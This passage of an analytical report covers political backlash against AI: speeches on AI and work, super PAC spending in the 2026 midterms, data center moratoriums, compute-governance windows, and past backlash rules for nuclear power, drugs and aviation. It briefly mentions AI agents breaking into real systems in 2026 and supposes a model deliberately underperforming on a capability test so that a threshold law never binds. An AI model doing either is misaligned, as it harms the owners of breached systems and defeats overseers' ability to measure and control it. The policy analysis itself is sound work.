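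Chueri and Törnberg then used a language model to classify what speakers wanted governments to do about AI and work. They tested the model on speeches that a person had already classified, and its judgments of whether a speech was relevant matched the person's 98 percent of the time. The proposals were harder to classify, but the agreement was still good.

| Proposed response | Share of all mentions |
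|---|---|
| Help firms adopt AI and invest in it | 55.2% |
| Regulate or restrict it | 21.8% |
| Train workers | 20.6% |
| Compensate people who lose out | 2.3% |

Politicians who discussed AI and work mentioned promoting AI about two and a half times as often as restricting it. Restriction was clearly the leading response only on the radical left, while green parties were evenly divided. Radical-right parties, like conservatives and liberals, treated AI mainly as an opportunity. Yet Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found that workers exposed to robots are more likely to vote for the radical right, so these voters may be electing politicians who want more automation.

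Parties in government were also more favorable to AI than parties in opposition, even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for ideology, country and year. If this holds in the United States, some of the winners who campaigned against data centers will become less strict once they are responsible for jobs and tax revenue, though they could equally use their new power to do what they promised.

The study classifies only speeches about AI and work, and politicians may be more inclined to restrict AI when they talk about safety or children. The speeches it covers end in April 2026, before most of the agent incidents and the midterm campaign.

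### Which of these reactions speed explains

Luccioni and LaCroix complain that nobody can tell what protests against AI are about, with posters showing killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures on how much water chatbots use. They also think that AI executives encourage talk of catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful. That explanation does not fit the agent incidents well, because agents broke into real systems and the companies had to account for it. But the complaint about vagueness is fair, and also applies to claims about speed. "AI is moving too fast" can refer to what the models can do, how quickly employers adopt them, or how quickly fields near people's homes become construction sites.

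General concern about AI has stayed level since 2023, so growth in its capability explains little of the timing of the response. Most people notice AI when it appears on their phones or affects their jobs or electricity bills, and they never see benchmark results.

Speed more plausibly contributes to the fear of losing jobs, as it did in Leicht's example of the weavers. Pessimism has grown fastest among young people, who have their whole careers ahead of them. However, this worry has not yet led to much binding regulation. Expecting AI to eliminate jobs over the next twenty years is different from having lost one, and the politics could shift quickly if there are sudden layoffs.

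Companies released agents before they could reliably keep them out of other people's systems, and more time for testing might have prevented some of the agents' attacks. But an agent developed slowly can also break into a computer, so to show that haste was the cause, investigators would have to find that a company skipped or shortened a test that would have caught the problem.

Fast AI progress has most clearly led to binding limits on data center construction. AI companies want enormous amounts of computing power at once, but power lines and generating stations take years to build. Local arguments are about the effects of this construction. In Monterey Park, California, 88 percent of voters approved a citywide data center ban that supporters presented as a way to protect air, drinking water, public health and utility rates, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently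 ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. In Texas, ranchers worried about water. All of these concerns would remain if AI stopped improving but construction continued.

The effect of data centers on electricity prices is less clear. They can raise prices by increasing demand, but so can more expensive natural gas, storm damage and the replacement of old power lines. Candidates had a political incentive to blame data centers for the whole increase, because voters notice them more than they notice grid equipment.

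The restrictions also fit the idea that governments most easily stop what already needs their permission. An American company can train and release an AI model without a license, but it needs local zoning approval and a grid connection to open a data center. The idea was drawn from the six earlier technologies, so AI provides some independent support for it.

### Data that would separate the causes

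Comparing countries would help show whether people are reacting to what AI can do or to data center construction. AI companies release most of their models in many countries at nearly the same time, but data centers are concentrated in a few places. Concern should therefore rise in all these countries after a major release if people are reacting to AI's abilities, and follow the number of megawatts under construction if they are reacting to data centers. The Swiss survey and the Pew series provide some of the data, but they use different questions, and the Swiss survey stops in 2023.

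Within the United States, researchers could record every proposed data center, including those nobody opposed, and match it to local electricity prices, jobs exposed to AI, and any later restriction. Neighboring towns near the same data center sometimes buy electricity from different utilities and have different bills, so comparing their votes would show how much the bills matter. Large warehouses could serve as a comparison because they bring trucks and noise but have no connection to AI.

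Pollsters would have to ask the same question every week or two to measure the effect of incidents, so that some answers came just before each disclosure and some just after. An experiment could separate the motives more directly by randomly assigning people to read a short news story about a new AI ability, a break-in by an AI agent, layoffs or a rising electricity bill, and then asking which specific rules they would support. A story about electricity bills might increase support for a data center ban but not for a law on testing models.

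Even then, it would be hard to tell whether people object to the speed of construction or the amount. A town may object to ten data centers even if they are built slowly. Northern Virginia built the world's largest cluster over more than two decades, while parts of Ohio and Texas have seen comparable construction within a few years. If opposition is stronger where the same amount was built in less time, that would be evidence that people object to the speed itself.

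## Does speed bring intervention sooner or outrun it?

Faster progress brings dangerous capabilities sooner. It may also anger people enough to bring rules sooner, but safety depends on which of the two moves up by more. Governments can therefore respond sooner and still fall further behind the technology.

### Why stalling might lead to harsher rules

Leicht aims his version of the provocation argument at accelerationists, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Their main request to the US government has been to leave AI unregulated, for example by blocking state laws without passing a federal one. Leicht thinks this approach can work for a few years and will then fail badly.

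One reason is that the public sees the harms of AI before it feels the benefits. People can tell when an AI agent's break-in happened and whom it harmed, but if AI helps find a drug, patients get it years later under a drug company's name. Leicht therefore expects each new advance to make AI less popular on balance. In April 2026, he estimated that capabilities exclusive to the leading models become widely available about nine months later, and he thought it quite plausible that misuse would cause serious harm before the 2028 presidential election. Without minimal rules, the least careful companies determine what the public sees first.

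Stalling also lets others write the rules. A company that insists there is no problem cannot easily propose a solution to it. When an accident or a dramatic poll makes politicians act, they will use whatever drafts exist, and accelerationists will have written none of them. The steamboat laws support this part of the argument, since accidents tend to win votes for existing proposals.

Leicht expects the reckoning around the 2028 primaries, which reward candidates on the political extremes. A moderate whose rival has just called for a pause will need an answer, and Leicht admits he doesn't know what it should be. He wants the industry to support a fairly broad federal law in 2027 that includes at least help for workers and outside oversight of AI companies. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), Democrats won control of Congress in November, so such a law would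 now need their support.

Stalling has worked so far in the narrow sense that Congress has passed no broad AI law. Proposals have become harsher, up to Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence, but the agent incidents of 2026 could explain that even if stalling had no effect. The town votes on data centers fit Leicht's prediction better, because voters who wanted to do something about AI often had only a ban or a moratorium to vote for. A better test would be to compare states that passed modest AI laws early, such as California, with similar states that passed none, and see where later proposals were stricter.

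### Leading the Future and the Bores race

The accelerationists' main political organization is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, as *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports.

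Leading the Future hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily against a few critics of the industry in 2024 to make other politicians afraid to cross it. Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress in Manhattan.

Leicht thought Bores was a poor target, because even many people in the industry could accept his proposals. The attacks made him better known and brought him donations. They also drew in Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

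Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on June 23, 2026. Lasher had 39 percent of the vote and Bores had 35 percent in the unofficial count reported in PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First had spent about $15 million for him. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counts the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election.

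It was an odd victory, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), a critic of Leading the Future noted that the group did not celebrate, and took this as a sign that it knew it had not caused Bores's defeat. The governor and the retiring congressman also supported Lasher, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. Nobody knows how many votes Bores lost because of the attacks.

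Leicht had predicted this uncertainty before the vote, writing that Bores might well lose but that people would keep arguing about why. That is a serious problem for a strategy that depends on fear, because other politicians have to believe that the money caused the loss.

The AI super PACs became more cautious after the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest sum for such a race was $4.8 million, which groups linked to Leading the Future spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

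Fairshake had a bad year too. Although it reported winning 86 of 93 races, its candidates won all 74 they were expected to win but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Fairshake had taken credit for Sherrod Brown's defeat in 2024, but this time Brown won his Senate race even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him.

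These losses are weaker evidence against the strategy than they look. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported lost, so part of the explanation is that Republicans did badly. Election results also can't show whether the spending deterred other lawmakers, as Bores had warned it would, because a legislator who quietly dropped an AI bill after watching Bores's campaign would not appear in them. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican legislator whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, was not deterred. He attacked the AI super PACs in his campaign and won a state Senate race.

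### How the chance to act can disappear

The argument that progress outruns intervention is partly that legislatures are slow. In a more worrying version, governments recognize the need to act only when they can no longer do much. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what could put AI beyond the reach of governments that had decided to restrain it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to superintelligence development.

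The paper describes a hypothetical agreement among countries to ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power. Governments would gather large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centers and check each other's compliance. The agreement could work only as long as training a dangerous model requires a very large cluster. Barnett lists 15 developments that would weaken the agreement or make it impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

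| Reversal | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | More efficient training methods, the release of a dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips that nobody can trace, a society that depends on AI |
| Possible | 4 | Political influence of AI companies, countries' refusal to allow inspections |

As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model can be trained on fewer chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need only 100 after a little over six years at the slow end of that range, or after about 20 months at the fast end. Inspectors can find a building that holds 100,000 chips, but they would miss some clusters small enough to fit in a room.

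Releases are even harder to undo. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights (the numbers that training produces) of the best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Once a company publishes the weights, a limit on training doesn't stop people from running copies. Keeping a model secret doesn't fully solve the problem, because there is no known way for one country to prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

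Dependence on AI hinders intervention more slowly. As companies, armies and ordinary people come to rely on AI, restricting it becomes more disruptive, and investors will have funded data centers on the assumption that progress continues. AI companies also gain money and influence to fight restrictions. Barnett considers this influence reversible, and the midterm results are consistent with that.

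The evidence on dependence is mixed. About a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day, yet most Americans think AI is moving too fast, so using the technology has not made people want more of it. But a person can stop using a chatbot far more easily than a hospital can replace a system that runs its wards. Barnett's agreement would limit this disruption by letting people keep the models they already have.

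Rapid growth still leaves some options for intervention. Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centers, which makes it easier to track, and a handful of factories produce nearly all the advanced chips. Barnett worries about the absolute number of chips outside those data centers, which is growing quickly in smaller countries.

Barnett sees no clear point of no return on any of these paths and concludes that governments should act early. But an unknown deadline is a reason to act at any time, so it gives little help in choosing a date. The argument works better for cheap preparations, which are most of what the paper recommends. Governments would track chips, fund research on monitoring them and require companies to report what their models can do, without stopping development.

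### Public anger and foreign rivals

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, list seven things that could slow the path from human-level AI to superintelligence. Most are technical or economic, such as running out of training data, but one is a deliberate slowdown after accidents, misuse or public anger. They think a large, visible accident, or even a near miss, could change public opinion and the law so much that the next big step becomes politically or commercially impossible, even if companies have the knowledge and money to take it.

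Rivalry between countries might overpower the brake. Genewein and colleagues cite the theory that states which adopt powerful technologies tend to survive and expand, while those that resist lose influence. A country that slows down alone also risks losing work to places with weaker rules. Genewein and colleagues leave the strength of the brake as an open research question.

If rivalry between countries discourages regulation, backlash should succeed most easily where a country gives up little by acting. The European Union lost no ground to China when it banned nudification apps. An American town that refuses a data center can expect another town to accept it, so local anger can produce many bans without slowing the country much. Limits on training the most capable models are the hardest to impose, because a rival would gain most from ignoring them.

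### A warning three years ahead

A hypothetical example combines the two arguments. Suppose a warning event, such as a serious accident, comes 36 months before a dangerous capability, and the response lag is 24 months. Binding rules then arrive 12 months before the capability.

Now suppose that AI develops m times as fast after the warning. The gap shrinks to 36/m months, so

margin = 36/m − lag

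At double speed, the gap is 18 months. If the lag is still 24 months, rules arrive 6 months late. They arrive on time only if public anger cuts the lag to 18 months or less, a reduction of at least a quarter.

| Speed | Gap between warning and capability | Rules with a 24-month lag | Cut in the lag needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 months | 12 months early | none |
| 1.5 | 24 months | just in time | none |
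| 2 | 18 months | 6 months late | 25% |
| 3 | 12 months | 12 months late | 50% |
| 4 | 9 months | 15 months late | 63% |

Intervention that arrives just in time meets only a low standard. To keep the original 12-month margin at double speed, anger would have to cut the lag by three quarters, to 6 months.

In the provocation argument, the lag depends on speed. Suppose the lag is 24 × m^(−a) months, where m is the speed of development relative to normal and a measures how strongly speed shortens the lag. If a is 0, speed has no effect. If a is 1, doubling the speed halves the lag, and rules always arrive before the capability. At a = 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the lag by 29 percent, and rules arrive a month early. Once development is more than 2.25 times as fast as normal, governments still act sooner than they would at a slower pace, but only after the capability has arrived.

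To refute the outrunning argument, a study would have to show that the lag before regulation shrinks enough as technology speeds up, not just that faster technologies are regulated sooner. For any a below 1, there is some speed at which the lag does not shrink enough.

The example also uses one speed for both how quickly AI spreads through society, which is mostly Leicht's concern, and how quickly it becomes more capable, which is mostly Barnett's. Releasing a fairly weak system widely could bring the warning earlier. If the warning came 48 months before the capability at normal speed, doubling the pace of development would leave 24 months, which is just enough. The worst case is a laboratory that develops quickly but releases little, because the capability gets closer while the public has seen nothing to be angry about.

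### How long rules take in practice

Real response lags vary enormously. With a warning 36 months ahead, each lag allows a certain maximum speed before rules arrive late.

| From | To | Lag | Fastest speed at which rules are on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualized images from Grok | EU ban on nudification apps | 11 months | 3.3 times normal |
| Three Mile Island | US rule on emergency planning | 19 months | 1.9 |
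| ChatGPT's release | EU duties for general-purpose models | 32 months | 1.1 |
| European Commission's AI Act proposal | EU duties for high-risk uses | 79 months | 0.5 |
| Unlabeled GM soybeans | EU labeling and tracing rules | over 7 years | 0.4 |

The last two would be late even if AI developed at its normal pace.

Anger explains only part of these differences. The nudification ban was quick partly because European lawmakers were already amending the AI Act and could add it. Nuclear regulators could act quickly after Three Mile Island because they already had the necessary powers. Creating an agency or negotiating a new law takes years, however upset people are.

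If a government starts work the day a leading laboratory first shows a dangerous ability, and that ability is widely available after Leicht's nine months, even a response as quick as the nudification ban comes two months late.

Rules can also take effect before anyone enforces them. If a law takes effect after 18 months but inspectors start a year later, the relevant lag is 30 months. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, researchers and other experts in 2024. The experts agreed that enforcement will matter more than technical details or scope in keeping AI rules useful as the technology changes. Very few of them came from industry.

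Governments can shorten the lag by preparing before any warning comes. Suppose half of the 24 months goes to setting up an agency and learning to track chips. A government that has already done this work needs only 12 months after the warning, so its rules arrive on time even at triple speed and without a burst of anger.

### Should accelerationists accept early rules?

In the April Fools' post *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, Petillo jokes that two opposing movements would each do better with the other's tactics. PauseAI campaigns to slow AI down, while e/acc, short for effective accelerationism, seeks to speed it up. Petillo advises accelerationists to accept reasonable safety measures at once, arguing that racing ahead will cause a disaster like Chernobyl and a slowdown that could last decades.

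Leicht argues much the same in earnest. Modest rules can be seen as insurance against a crackdown. For example, if modest rules slow progress by 10 percent for ten years, we lose one year of progress. If we would lose five years in a crackdown, the rules are worth accepting when they lower the chance of one by more than 20 percentage points. There is no good estimate of how much they would lower it.

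Nuclear power gives reason to doubt that early rules protect an industry from stricter ones later. American reactors needed federal licenses long before the accident at Three Mile Island, but the accident still led to much stricter rules. Early rules protect an industry only if they prevent a disaster, or if people trust the regulator enough after one not to demand more.

Even if the whole industry would gain from the insurance, a single company might not pay for it. Its rivals would share the benefit, and investors who plan to sell their shares next year have little interest in what Congress does in 2029. Leicht does not expect Leading the Future to change course, but he hopes other people with money in technology will pay for a more moderate group.

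### Should safety advocates welcome speed?

The other half of the joke is that work on today's smaller AI harms may prevent the accidents that would have alarmed the public, like making a car sturdier so that it "can drive more smoothly off a cliff". According to the post, the worst dangers of superintelligent AI will give no clear evidence until it is too late. The joke implies that people who fear AI should welcome haste, because it causes accidents that lead to rules.

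Petillo then signals that the argument is a joke by telling anyone it persuaded to check the date, and warns that attempts at "3D Chess" with complex systems have unintended and perhaps irreversible consequences. One reader still took half of it seriously, rejecting the advice to safety advocates but agreeing that accelerationists would be better off with a slowdown now. Another thought that a clever scheme could be right in principle, but that anyone proposing one would have to account for the many ways such schemes go wrong.

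Accelerationists can justify accepting early rules more easily than safety advocates can justify welcoming accidents. Accelerationists would be accepting limits on themselves for their own protection, whereas safety advocates would be letting other people get hurt for the sake of a law that may never pass. If the public found out, it would have good reason not to trust those advocates again.

Political reactions are also too unpredictable to plan around. The government sent in the army against the Captain Swing riots and left threshing machines legal. European workers who were more exposed to industrial robots turned toward the radical right, which campaigns mostly against immigration. The agent break-ins of 2026 barely moved American opinion on the pace of AI. Another of the post's readers noted that the famous nuclear accidents all involved civilian power, so they are weak evidence of how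 governments respond when a technology is part of an arms race.

The plan also contradicts itself, because it rests on the belief that the worst dangers stay hidden but can work only if a warning is clear enough to change the law. If small accidents look nothing like the large danger, the public may demand rules about chatbots and children while the systems that pose the large danger go unregulated. If no warning comes, the advocates will have helped bring the danger forward, leaving safety researchers less time to prepare.

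### Rules that come too early

People who accept that AI is dangerous sometimes argue for waiting to regulate it. If a rule takes effect years before the danger, companies pay for tests that find nothing, and opponents can cite those results later, when the case for strict rules is much stronger. Early rules may also write into law a testing method that soon proves useless.

There are few clear examples of early rules discrediting later ones. American officials loosened the recombinant DNA guidelines when the expected diseases failed to appear, as they should with a cautious rule. The EU postponed its high-risk duties before they applied, so companies' experience of complying with them cannot have been the reason. Ojanen and colleagues link the EU's turn toward deregulation to growing competition between the major powers.

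Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, finds it hard to reconcile the claim that rules would be premature with Anthropic's attempt to automate AI research as soon as possible. If companies expect systems that can do this within a few years, and laws take two years or more, a law is unlikely to come too early. In the 36-month example, a government that starts work a year after the warning has no time to spare at normal speed, and is a year late if development is 1.5 times as fast.

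A legislature can avoid some of this by passing a law now that binds companies only once their models reach a certain level of ability. The law imposes little burden while models are weak, and most of the lag is over before the warning comes. But someone has to measure that ability correctly, and Barnett notes that current tests often miss important capabilities and that their results are hard to translate into a level of risk. If the threshold is too high, or a company's model deliberately does badly on the test, the law will not bind anyone.

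## Do interventions born of backlash make people safer?

Rules can be introduced in time and still fail to reduce the danger. After an accident or a scare, governments often have to act before anyone knows what people will do instead of the restricted activity. Economists have measured the effects of several of these responses. Germany's decision to close its nuclear plants probably shortened more lives than it protected, while rules adopted after plane crashes helped make flying extremely safe.

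### Germany's reactor closures

Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors soon after the March 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, and the last three in April 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly power plant records and machine learning to estimate that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, and most of the estimated cost comes from deaths caused by the extra air pollution.

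The size of the harm is less certain than its existence. In their 2019 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues had estimated a higher cost of about $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from deaths. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the working paper's figure of 1,100 excess deaths a year.

Closing reactors reduces the risk of accidents, but only slightly. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents that released large amounts of radioactive material, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, closing ten reactors prevents about 0.0014 accidents a year. For this to be worth even €3 billion a year, an accident would have to cost more than €2 trillion, and the Japanese government's estimates for Fukushima are less than a tenth of that. Two accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the true rate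 would have to be at least ten times higher for the benefit to reach €3 billion a year.

Supporters of the phase-out also argue that it helped wind and solar power grow. If Germany would have built fewer wind farms had it kept its reactors running, the closures caused less coal burning than a simple comparison suggests. But Germany could have closed its coal plants before its reactors, which would have kept most of the health benefit of the new wind farms.

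### Japan after Fukushima

Japan had been getting about 30 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. Within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, it had shut down every reactor, according to the industry outlet World Nuclear News (*Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*). Utilities switched to fossil fuels and raised their prices.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, found that higher electricity prices in Japan led people to use less energy, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result. Prices rose more in some regions than in others, partly because some had relied more on nuclear power, so the researchers could separate the effect of prices from that of a cold winter. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities with about 28 percent of Japan's population,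 which would be about 4,600 if scaled up to the whole country.

In the research brief *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi compare these deaths with the 130 projected from radiation and the 1,232 that resulted from the evacuation. They suggest that ending nuclear production contributed to more deaths than the accident did.

This is the wrong comparison for judging the shutdown, because closing reactors could not undo the accident. Its benefit was a lower risk of another accident while the remaining reactors still had the weaknesses that Fukushima had exposed. By December 2022, the abstract no longer made the comparison, though it still reported the cold-weather deaths. Most of the deaths from the accident also came from a government response, the evacuation.

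The government could have prevented some of the deaths the shutdown caused, for example by paying older people's heating bills. Instead it ran campaigns to save electricity. The economists Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that these campaigns increased deaths on very hot days because people used less air conditioning.

### The 1962 drug law

Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. Fewer than 20 of them were American. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. Her authority came from a 1938 law that Congress had passed after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. An earlier backlash had produced a rule that protected people from a different drug more than 20 years later.

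The thalidomide scandal then helped pass the drug amendments of 1962, which made companies prove that a new drug works and ended a system in which a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time. Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been pursuing a drug bill for years, mainly over prices, and got the votes he needed because of the scandal.

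In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the law had done more harm than good. American companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year in the decade or so before it and about 16 a year afterward. His statistical model, fitted to the earlier years, predicted about 41 a year without the law. He also looked at whether doctors kept prescribing new drugs after trying them. He concluded that they had quickly dropped useless ones even before 1962, so the law had little waste left to prevent. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines.

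The number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, however, and it fell in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, whose rules were looser. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the American rules, those rules roughly doubled the cost of finding a drug, a large effect but much smaller than the whole decline. Counting new drugs also gives a minor variation on an old pill the same weight as a cure.

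Peltzman's claim about useless drugs has held up less well. Under the 1962 law, the FDA had outside experts review whether drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone were also effective. By 1984 it had reached decisions on nearly 3,300 products and found 1,051 of them, almost a third, ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for decades. Some sold very little, so the share of spending wasted on them may have been much smaller than a third.

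Later evidence suggests that the system did harm mainly through delay, and that reviews can be sped up without giving up the tests. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that the faster reviews took away at most about 56,000 years, even if they caused all the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe.

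### Aviation rules written after crashes

In August 1986 an airliner and a small private plane collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Congress responded by requiring airliners to carry equipment that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. The deadline for larger airliners was the end of 1993, more than seven years after the crash. After that, no US airliner was in a fatal midair collision until January 2025, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington and 67 people died. The two aircraft were flying too low for the equipment to give its instructions, because a command to descend is dangerous near the ground.

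Midair collisions were already rare by 1986 and air traffic control was improving, so the equipment does not deserve all the credit. But it addressed exactly what had gone wrong, and passengers could keep flying while airlines installed it.

Another aviation rule was much less suited to the accident that prompted it. In February 2009 a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people, after the captain reacted wrongly to a warning that the plane was losing lift. Congress then required copilots as well as captains to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, with some exceptions, but both pilots in the crash had more than that. Supporters of the rule often cite the excellent safety record of US airlines over the next 15 years. The same law also improved training for this kind of emergency and led to stricter rest rules for pilots, so it is impossible to tell from that record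 which of the changes helped.

Regulators have sometimes rejected a popular safety rule because it might push people toward something more dangerous. Parents may hold a child under two on their lap during a flight, although investigators have long urged the Federal Aviation Administration to require a separate safety seat. Some families would drive instead, because they would usually have to buy another ticket. A 2003 study led by the pediatrician Thomas Newman estimated that the requirement would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in plane crashes. Extra road deaths would cancel this out if more than about 5 to 10 percent of the families switched to driving.

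### American reactors after Three Mile Island

The official inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that poor training and confusing control rooms mattered more than faulty equipment. Regulators then required better training, clearer instruments and emergency plans. The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. The utilities had a strong motive to cooperate because an accident at any plant could close all of them.

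Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which show how often something goes wrong, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to between one and two by the early 1990s. In the 1996 study *Learning by Accident?*, Paul David, Roland Maude-Griffin and Geoffrey Rothwell found that the risk of unplanned outages fell after Three Mile Island. Reactors also ran more of the time, producing 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000.

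Part of this improvement has other causes. Operators gained experience, and Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram attribute a 10 percent rise in output to the deregulation of electricity markets and the sale of plants to specialized companies. These changes began only in the late 1990s, so they can explain only the last part of the improvement up to 2000. Severe accidents are too rare for anyone to measure directly whether they became less likely.

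The rules that followed Three Mile Island also made new reactors more expensive, and utilities that gave up on reactors often burned coal instead. So the rules could have made each reactor safer but the country as a whole less safe. Whether they did depends on how many reactors they prevented, and researchers still disagree about how much of the rise in costs came from regulation.

### What the better rules had in common

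| Response | Does it target the actual hazard? | What replaced the restricted activity? | Did the activity move abroad? | Could governments revise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German reactor closures | Yes, but a small one | Mostly coal power and imports | Partly, through imported electricity | Hardly, once demolition began |
| Japanese reactor shutdown | Yes | Fossil fuels and less heating | No | Yes, nine reactors had restarted by late 2019 |
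| 1962 drug law | Useless drugs more than unsafe ones | Older drugs or no treatment | Partly, because companies launched some drugs in Europe first | Yes, with faster reviews from 1992 |
| Collision equipment | Yes | Nothing, because planes kept flying | No | Yes |
| Reactor rules after Three Mile Island | Yes | Existing reactors kept running, but some utilities built coal plants instead of new ones | No | Partly |

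The rules with the best results changed how people did something without stopping them from doing it. Shutdowns did worse because people still needed electricity and got it from more dangerous or more expensive sources. The speed of the response mattered less in these cases. Germany acted within days, but its shutdowns had worse results than the collision equipment, which took seven years.

A ban can still work if there is a safe replacement. In the 1970s American consumers turned against spray cans whose gases damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of those gases. Chemical companies developed substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join, so companies had little reason to move production there. Governments have tightened the treaty several times as evidence came in, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

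### What data center moratoriums regulate

The main American backlash against AI has produced limits on data center construction. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first statewide moratorium on July 14, 2026. According to *Pausing Progress?* by ACEC, an association of engineering companies, the order pauses certain environmental permits for up to a year for data centers that use 50 megawatts or more. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* notes that the order also directs the state's environmental department to propose ways to address concerns about how data centers operate.

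These measures fit the complaints behind them fairly well. In Texas, people were angry about water and about a sales tax exemption for data centers, which Ruddock says costs close to $3.3 billion. ABC News reports that David Crowley, Wisconsin's governor-elect, is considering rules that would make developers disclose their water and energy use, require community support and protect other customers from the cost. Companies are already responding with promises to accept fewer subsidies, keep fewer secrets or pay more to towns that let them build (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*).

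None of this makes an AI model safer. A company can fully obey New York's order and still release a model it has never tested for dangerous abilities. The order doesn't apply to existing data centers, where companies train and run today's models. If the hazard is AI systems escaping human control, these moratoriums can help only by slowing the growth of computing power.

### How much construction they have delayed

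By October 2026, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centers, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). These measures appear to have delayed only a small share of planned construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports on a project-by-project audit by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction. SemiAnalysis expected delays to three projects, which account for about 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned in places with a moratorium. The other projects already had their permits, lay outside the restricted area or did not need a permit until the pause was over. The audit left out a pause in Texas.

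Zafar (2026), in *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide*, gives a single-quarter figure that sounds far larger. The two figures may conflict less than they seem to, because a gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs roughly $50 billion with its chips, so $130 billion could be as little as 2.6 gigawatts. If the $130 billion covers only buildings, it would represent several times more capacity. A stalled project may also restart later or move to a neighboring county.

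Construction was running late for other reasons too. In February, before most of the moratoriums, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to half of the world's data center projects due that year could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment.

The 2.3 gigawatts of capacity equal about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2027. If they never open, assuming that all American computing power would be 6 percent lower exaggerates the effect. Even then, if computing power would otherwise quadruple every year, as in Gan's scenario, AI companies would be only about 16 days behind. Halving computing power would put them six months behind.

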